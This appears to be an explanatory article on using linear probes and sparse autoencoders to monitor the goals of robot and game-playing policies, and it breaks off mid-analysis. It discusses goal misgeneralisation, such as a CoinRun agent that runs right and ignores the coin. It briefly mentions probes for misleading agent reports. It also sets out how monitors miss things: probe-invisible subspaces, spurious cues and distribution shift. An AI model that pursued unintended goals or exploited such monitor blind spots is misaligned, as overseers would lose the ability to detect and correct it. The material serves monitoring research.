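# Sparse autoencoder features and linear probes for monitoring goals in neural policies

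## What are neural policies, linear probes and sparse autoencoders?

A neural policy is a neural network that has learned to choose actions. It takes in observations, such as camera images or the screen of a video game, sometimes with a written instruction, and outputs the next action. Neural policies move robot arms, play games and, when the network is a language model with access to software tools, carry out tasks on a computer. People who oversee a policy want to know its goal, but its actions may reveal the goal late or not at all. Researchers therefore look for signs of the goal in the numbers the network computes while choosing an action. They usually use a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property in those numbers. A newer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to break the numbers into many parts that a person can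 inspect one by one.

### A robot and six objects

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For example, it might control a robot arm at a table with six objects within reach, given the instruction "pick up the butter". *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes like this from LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks. These scenes are useful because several actions would be sensible at the same table, and only the instruction determines which one is correct.

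At every step, the policy passes the image and the instruction through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. A position is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming movement. In OpenVLA, an open-source VLA policy, researchers can read activations at 33 depths, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Almost none of these numbers means anything to a person by itself.

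A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting arrangement to success or the time limit. Rollouts run in closed loop, which means the policy's actions affect the images it receives next. If the arm nudges the butter aside, the next camera image shows the butter in its new place, and the policy has to adjust. Tests on recorded images lack this feedback, so small errors don't accumulate as they would in real use.

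Goal-relevant information is anything in the activations that bears on what the policy is trying to achieve. For the robot, it includes the object named in the instruction, the current subgoal, the progress so far and the next intended movement. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) expressed this information as true-or-false statements about a bowl that the arm had to put on a plate. "Should move towards the bowl" is true at the start of a rollout. Once the gripper has closed on the bowl, it becomes false and "should move towards the plate" becomes true. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid of squares and looked for the location of the goal square, the agent's own position and its next several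 moves.

### Why watching the policy may not be enough

A robot policy told to pick up the butter can do so without following the instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies that succeeded in at least 98 percent of LIBERO-Object rollouts. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, the policies still completed the original task in 49 to 87 percent of rollouts. When they kept the scene the same but named a different object on the table, 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts still went to the object named in the original instruction. The scene alone could trigger the familiar behaviour, which an ordinary success rate would not reveal.

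A robot policy can reach the right object without locating it in the current image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such shortcuts. In one, the policy moves the arm to wherever the task in that scene has always taken it. In the other, it uses the object's name in the instruction to select the spot where that object stood during training. As long as the object is in its usual place, the gripper ends up at the same point whether the policy uses either shortcut or finds the object in the image. When the researchers moved the requested object and left the instruction unchanged, five of their six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old spot, and the sixth reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

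Failures can also be ambiguous. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. The cause may be a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a decision to close too early. A policy that never reaches its target may lack the skill to do so, which makes the failure weak evidence about its goal. Arghal and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they placed a key in grid mazes that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and it is hard to tell from its path whether that was a second goal or a habit from other puzzles.

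### Goal misgeneralisation and the CoinRun agent

The best-known case of a policy with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the policy avoided enemies and obstacles as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

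This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions. If the player had lost its skill, it would have died or got stuck. The reward was specified correctly, since the player earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour the first.

The policy might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the policy ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Inferring the goal from the critic would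 have given "reach the wall", which doesn't match the behaviour, so a signal inside a network that looks like a goal may not be the goal the policy acts on.

How often the policy gets the coin is also a poor guide to its goal, because a player who runs right bumps into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The normally trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

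More varied training helps policies learn the intended goal. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the policy much more likely to go for the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal reason why rare exceptions may still be too few. Suppose situations that separate the intended goal from its stand-in make up a share α of training, returns run from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average, so if α is no larger than ε, training may well settle on it.

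Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer some evidence that "goal" is more than a figure of speech for neural policies. They trained 108 maze-running agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, then put them in mazes with two objects, a choice the agents had never faced. They fitted one score per object to some of each agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target, so an agent's goal may depend on parts of its training history that can't be inferred from its current task.

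### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation and returns a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it. For a yes-or-no property such as "the target is the butter", a score above some threshold counts as yes. To choose among six objects, a probe uses a set of weights for each object and picks the object with the highest score. To estimate a quantity such as distance to the target, it returns the score itself.

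In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe measures the policy without changing it. Researchers freeze the policy, collect activations for which they know the right answer, and adjust w and b to make the probe's errors on those examples as small as possible.

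Lu and colleagues, for example, ran OpenVLA on ten pick-and-place tasks until they had five successful rollouts of each. At every step they saved the model's activations, while detector functions in the simulator recorded which of 236 statements about the objects and the arm were true. They trained two probes at each of the 33 depths, one for object states and one for action states. They tested the probes on whole rollouts held out from training, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a probe could otherwise do well by having seen almost the same moment before. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent at most of the depths.

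That figure can be misleading. The researchers discarded statements that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of frames, but a statement true in 3 percent of frames could stay, and a probe that always output "no" would be correct about it 97 percent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes another safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the accuracy reflects the probe's capacity to fit patterns and is little evidence about the policy.

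A high score on a fair test shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, but not that the policy uses it. A low score does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the activations may hold it in a form that no single weighted sum can recover. For example, Arghal and colleagues found that their grid-world agent's activations held a rough map of the grid in non-linear form.

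### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation rarely means anything on its own. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties than the layer has coordinates by representing them as overlapping directions. Each property is then spread over many coordinates, so each coordinate carries a little of many properties. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, because single units can also respond to unrelated things when there are enough coordinates to keep them separate.

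A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation into a code, which has one number for each of a large set of learned directions and is almost entirely zeros. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the few directions whose numbers are not zero, each scaled by its number. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is a feature. Training rewards an accurate rebuild from few features and uses no labels, so any names are added afterwards by people or programs that check when each feature is active. Some features closely match a human concept, and others match none.

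Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the appeal of sparse autoencoders with an invented code of six numbers for a robot that is about to pick up a bowl. Three features are above zero, named "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is at zero. Together, these values suggest that the policy is about to close the gripper too soon, which someone watching the arm could not tell. A probe for "gripper closing next" would have detected that the gripper was about to close, if someone had thought to train it, but not that this was too soon.

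### How to score a monitor

A monitor turns activations into an alarm, and there are two standard measures of how well it does this. The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, it stays meaningful when bad cases are rare, unlike plain accuracy.

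The second is the false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, which is the share of good cases that set off the alarm. It depends on the threshold that whoever runs the monitor chooses. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues set theirs at the score where a small fixed fraction of successful rollouts would trigger a false alarm.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few bad runs at a low false alarm rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained linear probes to detect misleading reports by language-model agents that work with software tools. A hypothetical monitor for the same task, with invented figures, might have an AUROC of 0.97 and catch 60 percent of bad runs at a false alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 20 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If 10 runs in 1,000 were bad, the monitor would catch two of them and raise about ten false alarms at the 1 percent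 rate, or catch six and raise about twenty at the 2 percent rate.

Both measures are also reliable only if the test resembles real use. Distribution shift, a difference between a monitor's training data and the data it is later used on, can make a monitor that tested well fail without warning. Lu and colleagues trained their probes only on successful rollouts, so the probes had no examples of activations from failing attempts. A probe for "heading for the coin" has a worse problem if its training data come only from CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right. Its labels would be equally correct for "heading right", and a test on similar levels would not show which of the two the probe had learned to detect.

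Whether sparse autoencoders can replace probes therefore depends on what an overseer can know in advance. A probe is trained to detect one property, which someone has to choose and label beforehand. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features to inspect, including some that nobody thought to look for, but the goal may not be among them, or may be spread across several. With either tool, a signal that tracks the goal in every test may still be one that the network never uses.

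## Why might a linear probe be too coarse for monitoring a policy's goal?

Researchers have used linear probes to read a robot's current subgoal and its progress through a task, and to predict a game-playing agent's later moves. But a probe's single score can combine several different causes, or track something that only happened to accompany the goal in the training data, and it doesn't reveal anything the probe's designer didn't think of. Some of these faults come from the probe's simple form, but others come from its labels, and a more detailed tool would share those.

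### What probes read in robot policies

Lu and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA to read object states and action states. Object states included whether one object was behind another and whether a drawer was open. Action states included which object the arm had grasped and which it should move towards. They expected object states to be easiest to read at early layers and action states at later ones, after the network had combined the image with the instruction, but they found no such pattern. Probes at the lowest layer did markedly worse, and accuracy was high for both kinds of state at most other layers. In these ten tasks, at least, an overseer could read OpenVLA's current subgoal from almost any layer.

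Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, asked a simpler question: how much of the task is left? They recorded the activations of π0.5, another open-source VLA policy, on 300 successful demonstrations of six simulated tasks. At step t of a demonstration that lasts T steps, the label is

time left = 1 − t/T

This falls steadily from 1 to 0, and nobody has to label anything by hand. During a rollout, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the time that would be left in a successful run of average length:

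lag = estimated time left − (1 − t/average length)

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.7 remains, the lag is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the lag is above its threshold.

On successful rollouts, the estimate explained 83 percent of the variation in the true time left (R² = 0.83). Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the monitor on 600 rollouts, half of them failures, although the probe's training data contained no failures. The monitor distinguished failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. Its AUROC was 0.788 on the harder problem of distinguishing the moments after a failure from all other moments. On tasks missing from the probe's training data, the AUROC for whole rollouts was 0.900.

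Subgoals are harder to read when the input doesn't specify them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, where an agent has to step on certain colours in a certain order. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal. The researchers trained a six-layer network to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents, without telling it which task an expert was doing. They then froze the network and trained a probe at each depth to identify which of the four subgoals the expert was pursuing.

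The probe's accuracy rose from 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. Guessing would give roughly 25 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the higher ones for OpenVLA, because this network has to infer the subgoal from the moves so far, and early in an episode those moves fit several subgoals. The probe assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as evidence built up. The 50 percent accuracy may therefore reflect the lack of evidence at many time steps, as well as any weakness in the probe.

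The depth where a property is easiest to read may also differ from the depth where it has the most effect. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode subgoals from the middle of the network up to its last layer, but altering activations to make the network pursue a chosen subgoal worked best in the middle.

### A plan decoded from a Sokoban agent

The most detailed probe of a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. Each of the agent's three layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and updates it three times before each move.

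Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, the researchers could fill them in only after each episode had ended.

The probe takes only the 32 numbers for one square as input. It has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of five answers, which is probably too few to compute much of a plan by itself. The researchers trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored it with macro F1, which weights the five answers equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. They also trained probes on the raw board as a baseline.

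The probes on the agent's memory far outperformed the baseline. Giving a probe the surrounding three-by-three patch as input improved the memory probes very little but helped the baseline a great deal. The agent therefore seems to store information about a square at that square's position in its memory.

The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected paths from boxes to targets, and they can reveal a mistake before the agent makes it. In some levels that Bush and colleagues built, the most obvious push blocks a corridor that has another box at its end. In five examples with a corridor 14 squares long, the decoded plan at first included that push, and the agent failed if it had to move at once. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the decoded path grew backwards from the end of the corridor, the push disappeared from the plan, and the agent solved the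 level.

The agent also acts on this information. In 200 levels where the agent normally takes a short path, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vectors to its memory to make it take a longer one. The agent took the longer path in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route and succeeded in 56 to 81 percent. Random vectors of similar size worked in 4 to 34 percent.

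Earlier work on chess pointed the same way, though with a more complicated probe. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) read the best move two turns ahead from the network of the chess program Leela with 92 percent accuracy. Their probe was bilinear, meaning it multiplied parts of the activations together instead of only adding them up. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, because looking ahead was likely to matter in these positions. The follow-up *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that accuracy falls for more distant moves and is low by the seventh, although still better than the same probe on a random network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead,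 so a network may not play the line decoded from it.

### Someone has to think of the question

In each of these results, a person first chose what to look for. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that a Sokoban agent would plan square by square. Lu and colleagues wrote a detector for each type of statement they wanted to read. If OpenVLA's activations also encoded an unintended aim, their probes would not have measured it.

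Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, make this limit exact. Take a set of k linear probes on one layer, with weight lists w₁ to wₖ. A change v in the activation leaves every score as it was if

w₁·v = w₂·v = … = wₖ·v = 0

Lee and Kondor call the set of all such changes the probe-invisible subspace. If the activation has d numbers, this subspace has at least d − k dimensions. For 236 yes-or-no statements and OpenVLA's 4,096 numbers, that leaves at least 3,860 dimensions in which the activation could change without altering any score. This count doesn't measure how much information the policy stores in those dimensions, which might be very little.

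An experiment with language models suggests that a set of probes can miss a lot. Lee and Kondor trained eight probes, six for types of harmful content and two for toxicity and sentiment. They then transferred a separate probe, for privacy violations, from one language model to two others. When the transfer could use the whole activation, the privacy probe's AUROC was 0.95 on one model and 0.93 on the other. When it could use only the directions that the eight probes register, the AUROC fell to 0.68 on both. Only 1.4 percent of the privacy probe's direction lay in the span of those directions, and the AUROC probably stayed above chance because privacy violations tend to occur together with other harms.

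### One score can have several causes

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so different activations can produce the same score. A large lag from the progress probe could mean that the gripper missed the object, dropped it or moved slowly, and each of these needs a different remedy. A policy that picks up the wrong object without delay might show no lag at all, although this is the worst of these cases for an overseer who cares about goals.

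*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) separately examines the components that a linear probe would add together, using another Sokoban network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. Of the 96 channels, the researchers found 59 that hold the plan. Some track where boxes will go, some track where the agent will go, and others combine several directions. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

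The plan channels also cover different time horizons. Suppose one box is about to cross a square to the right, and a second box will later cross the same square downwards. A short-term channel represents the move right, while a long-term channel already represents the move down. After the first box has passed, the move down appears in a short-term channel too. Earlier probes, including those of Bush and colleagues, pooled these channels. A probe that predicts only which way the next box will leave the square has no output for the second box's move.

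Taufeeque and colleagues compared the channels with probes by using each to force a different move. For box movements, the channels succeeded in 86.3 percent of trials and the probe in 82.5 percent, a small gap given the margins of error. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. These trials measure steering, and a probe that steers badly may still predict well. But the results suggest that the probe's direction mixes components that drive the next move with others that don't. In this network, individual channels could be interpreted without a dictionary, which is rarely possible in robot policies and language models.

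### A sum can miss a mismatch

One of the most useful alarms would go off when the arm is heading for an object other than the one in the instruction. Detecting this requires comparing the arm's target with the instructed object, and a linear probe can't always make that comparison with a weighted sum.

Take a table with only butter and milk on it. Let a be +1 if the instruction names the butter and −1 if it names the milk, and let b be +1 or −1 for the object that the arm is approaching. Suppose the activation holds a and b along two separate directions and holds nothing else about whether they agree. Any linear probe then has the form

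score = p·a + q·b + c

for some fixed numbers p, q and c. When a and b match, the two possible scores are c + (p + q) and c − (p + q), which average to c. When they differ, the scores are c + (p − q) and c − (p − q), which also average to c. No threshold can put both mismatches above it and both matches below it.

Lee and Kondor tested this case with artificial activations of 64 numbers that contained all the information needed to predict the labels, and the labels were perfect. A linear probe was right 50.1 percent of the time, about chance. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply numbers in the activation by one another, was right every time.

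Linear probes do better on real data. Lee and Kondor also looked for language-model replies that didn't suit the request, either because the model complied with a harmful request or because it refused a harmless one. They scored each request for risk and each reply for refusal. A weighted sum of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a rule that could multiply them reached 0.976. A robot policy might likewise represent "wrong object" along its own direction, where a linear probe could find it, but it isn't safe to assume so.

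### A cue that came along with the goal

In all ten tasks that Lu and colleagues used, the robot had to put a bowl on the plate. A probe could therefore predict "should move towards the plate" correctly by detecting a bowl in the gripper, without any information about the destination. The scenes were also nearly identical, since only the two black bowls changed places between tasks. Lu and colleagues say that this made probing much easier and may have hidden the difference they had expected between early and late layers. Accuracy above 90 percent is therefore weaker evidence about OpenVLA's goals than it appears.

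Robot policies may be especially prone to this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most of the features in the policies they studied matched memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. When activations carry so much information about which demonstration a scene resembles, a probe has many shortcuts available. If the butter is the target in every scene with a blue tablecloth, a probe for "the target is the butter" can learn to detect the tablecloth instead.

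A linear probe can become less accurate when the visual style of its input changes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew thousands of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles, with positions described in the same way in both. They trained probes to read the positions from the activations of DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabeled images. The probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true positions on new scenes in the same style, but only 0.65 on scenes in the other style. Much of the information the probes used carried over, but part of it was specific to the drawing style.

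### High accuracy is weak evidence of a linear representation

A linear probe can predict a property even if the network hasn't learned to represent that property along a direction. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They took points in a square, each described by two coordinates, and passed them through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network's output had about 100 numbers, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly. With enough random mixtures of an input, some weighted sum of them will be close to almost any smooth property of that input, so the probe would have succeeded regardless of what the network had learned.

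They therefore also run the prediction in reverse. An ordinary probe predicts a property from the activation, while the reverse test predicts the whole activation from the properties. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's variation that those properties account for. For the 12 position coordinates in the cartoon scenes, DINOv3 had an ordinary R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. An untrained copy of the network had a reverse R² of 0.02, so training had added some structure, but most of the variation in the trained network's activations had no linear relation to the positions.

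A property can have its own direction in the activations and still get a low reverse score. For example, a robot's target could take up one clean direction that accounts for a tiny part of the activation's variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their test underrates such properties, and say that a sparse autoencoder would detect them better. Their result does undermine the inference that an accurate probe shows how the network organises its inputs. The probe ignores the rest of the activation, which may affect behaviour in new conditions. Their test used vision networks rather than policies, so how far this applies to robot goals is still open.

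A practical safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the policy. Bush and colleagues used a probe on the raw board as their baseline, which rules out the possibility that the answer was easy to read from the input. An untrained copy also rules out the possibility that any large enough mixture of the input would have been enough.

### What a cheap score can do

Linear probes can still be useful as alarms. The progress probe has about 2,000 weights and takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, because the policy has already computed the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared it with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video and takes about 550 milliseconds. On whole rollouts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.909, while Robometer had 0.779 without extra training on their tasks and 0.922 after training on both successes and failures. SAFE, a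 small neural classifier also trained on failures, reached 0.930, so the probe was only slightly less accurate than the best of these more complex methods.

The probe did less well at raising the alarm in time. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, it had caught 19 percent of failures halfway through the rollout, 54 percent three quarters of the way through and 64 percent by the end. That could be enough if an alarm only calls a person over to look, but probably not if the alarm has to stop the arm before it does damage.

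Several probes can also run on the same layer, which avoids some of the limits of a single score. Lu and colleagues sent their probes' answers to a symbolic reasoning program, which can check them for contradictions, such as a bowl being on the plate and in the drawer at once. Lee and Kondor used the scores of 30 linear probes at each of two words to decide whether a subject and a verb agreed in number. In the largest of the three language models they tested, a weighted sum of the scores had an AUROC of 0.755, and a rule that multiplied two such sums had 0.955. The multiplying rule also beat probes that worked on the full activations of both words, by 20 to 32 percentage points. So a comparison that one linear probe can't make may need only a simple rule that combines the scores of several. An overseer who wants to know whether a robot is approaching the wrong object could train one probe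 for the instructed object and another for the approached object, and compare their answers.

### Is the probe too coarse, or are the labels too poor?

To find out why a probe performs poorly, it helps to change one thing at a time. If a richer probe does much better with the same labels, the original was too coarse. This happened with the artificial mismatch, where accuracy rose from chance to perfect. In Sokoban, a probe with nine times as many parameters barely improved on the small one, so patch size wasn't what limited the small probe's performance.

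A richer probe won't help if the labels are the problem. Even a far more complex classifier trained on Lu and colleagues' rollouts couldn't have learned to tell "holding the bowl" from "heading for the plate" in moments when the two always went together. To separate them, the training data needed tasks in which the robot carries bowls to other places. Lu and colleagues propose collecting data with more varied objects, layouts and goals.

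The progress probe's results on a real robot arm show how hard it can be to tell which problem one has. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 rollouts of each of six tasks and measured how well the probe separated moments after a failure from other moments. Its AUROC was 0.87 for stacking blocks, 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy without spilling any, and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. (The paper gives an average of 0.78 for the six tasks, but the scores it lists average 0.72.) The researchers suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. That would explain a score near 0.5, but 0.26 is worse than guessing. It means that the probe usually gave moments after a spill a lower lag than other moments.

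When the probe was trained only on other tasks, its AUROC for pouring beans was 0.84. The probe had the same linear form in both cases and its labels followed the same rule, so neither the form nor a lack of signal in the activations can easily explain the difference. The choice of training examples might explain it, or it might be chance, since there were only ten failures to test on.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without first choosing a question, but it would not by itself make up for poor examples. If people named its features using only Lu and colleagues' rollouts, they might find one that switches on when the gripper closes around the bowl and off when the bowl reaches the plate. They could call it "holding the bowl" or "heading for the plate", but they could not tell from those rollouts which name was right.

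## Does a policy act on the goal that a probe can decode?

A probe can correctly identify the object a robot was told to pick up while the arm reaches for a different one. Researchers have shown this by giving robot policies instructions that conflict with their habits. Other experiments change the activations directly. In some of them the robot's goal changes too, so at least part of the goal-relevant information in a policy affects its behaviour.

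### A new instruction for the same scene

Jiang and colleagues ran the test described earlier, in which only the name of the object to pick up changes. They used ten simulated scenes and six real ones, each with six objects within the arm's reach. In simulation, they tested two VLA policies (π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA), which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They tested only the VLA policies on the real arm. A trial counted towards an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

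| Setting | Policy | Went to the requested object | Went to the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Lack of skill doesn't explain these results, because all the simulated objects appeared in the training data and the policies went on to complete the original task in 69.5 to 95.0 percent of the simulated trials.

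The policies do use language in some settings. In LIBERO-Goal, another set of simulated tasks, ten tasks share one scene, so the image alone can't determine which one to do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, the success rate fell from at least 97 percent to between 4 and 12 percent.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern with an empty instruction. π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 percent on LIBERO-Goal, but only from 91.0 to 31.6 percent on LIBERO-Object, where each scene usually has only one task. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. Among other policies, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, succeeded in 96 percent of LIBERO-Object rollouts with no instruction, but the much smaller SmolVLA succeeded in none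 of 500.

Training does little to make a policy use the instruction if the scene already determines the task. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained with images but no instructions. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of rollouts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a policy that also received instructions.

### What the target probe measured

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the requested object could be decoded from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each policy on every combination of scene and requested object, 60 in simulation and 36 in the real scenes. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the instruction's words and trained a linear probe to identify the requested object from the average. The probe was almost always right on held-out combinations, both before and after the policy's final training on the robot tasks.

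This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the 60 simulated combinations contain only ten different sentences. Every instruction had the form "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", with only the object changing. The probe was usually tested on a sentence that had appeared in its training data with a different scene, and it used activations from the positions where the words entered the network. A text search for the object's name in the instruction would have been right every time.

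A more informative probe identified the scene almost perfectly from the same averages. The same sentence occurs in several scenes, so the policy must have mixed information from the images into the word positions.

The target probe rules out one explanation of the failures, that the object's name disappears from the activations as the network processes the instruction. But it doesn't show that the policy has matched the name to an object on the table. In both policies, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate network, the action expert, turns the result into movements. The probe covered only the instruction's words, so it also provides little evidence about the action expert's layers.

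Grant and colleagues used a classifier to decode the goal from both parts of π0.5. In the vision-language model, its accuracy rose from 56.4 percent at the first layer to 76.4 percent at layer 13 (counting from zero). In the action expert, it started at 64.0 percent, peaked at 66.4 percent and ended at 62.6 percent, so the action expert also carries some information about the goal. But when a policy does what it was told, the requested goal and the pursued goal are the same, so we can't tell which one a classifier trained on such rollouts has detected.

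### How much does the instruction affect the movement?

To test whether the changed instruction affected the planned movement, Jiang and colleagues applied each policy's final readout to its intermediate layers, which gives a rough prediction of the movement at each depth. Naming another visible object changed these predictions more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence generally changed them most. The comparison used one recorded rollout per policy. It measured only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the new predictions were any closer to the requested object.

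They also estimated how much each input contributes to the action expert through attention, the mechanism by which one position in a network takes in information from others. For each position that represents part of the coming movement, they added up the vectors it received from every source:

share of a source = length of its vector / sum of the lengths of all sources' vectors

In π0.5, the instruction's words accounted for 25.6 to 27.9 percent of the total on LIBERO, 9.7 percent on the real arm and about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, they accounted for 18.5 to 23.4, 13.5 and about 12 percent, respectively. A quarter of the total could easily be enough to decide between two objects, and the instruction can also influence the movement indirectly, although Jiang and colleagues describe these contributions as weak.

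In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an indirect route by blocking attention between parts of π0.5. When they stopped the action positions from attending to the instruction, success on LIBERO-Goal stayed at about 96 percent. When they instead stopped the image and instruction positions from attending to each other, success fell to 11.5 percent. The instruction apparently affects movement largely through the image positions, and Jiang and colleagues' measure would count that contribution as visual. Blocking this route may also damage the policy in other ways, since success on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 fell to zero, though π0.5 still succeeded in 77.0 percent of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts and 71.5 percent of LIBERO-Object rollouts.

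Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each policy on recorded scenes with an altered instruction, then restored the activation that the original instruction had produced at one layer. If this brought the predicted movement closer to the demonstrated one, the layer carried information from the instruction that affected the movement. Restoring the activation had a large effect when they had deleted the instruction or reversed a direction such as "left", and a comparatively small effect when they had named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the movement while barely changing the overall pattern of activations, so the size of a change in activations is a poor guide to its effect on the movement.

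This also limits what one can infer from Jiang and colleagues' last analysis. They broke π0.5's averaged instruction activations into 12 components, using the same components before and after its final training. For each component they asked how much of its variation only the scene or only the target could explain:

scene only = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

target only = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

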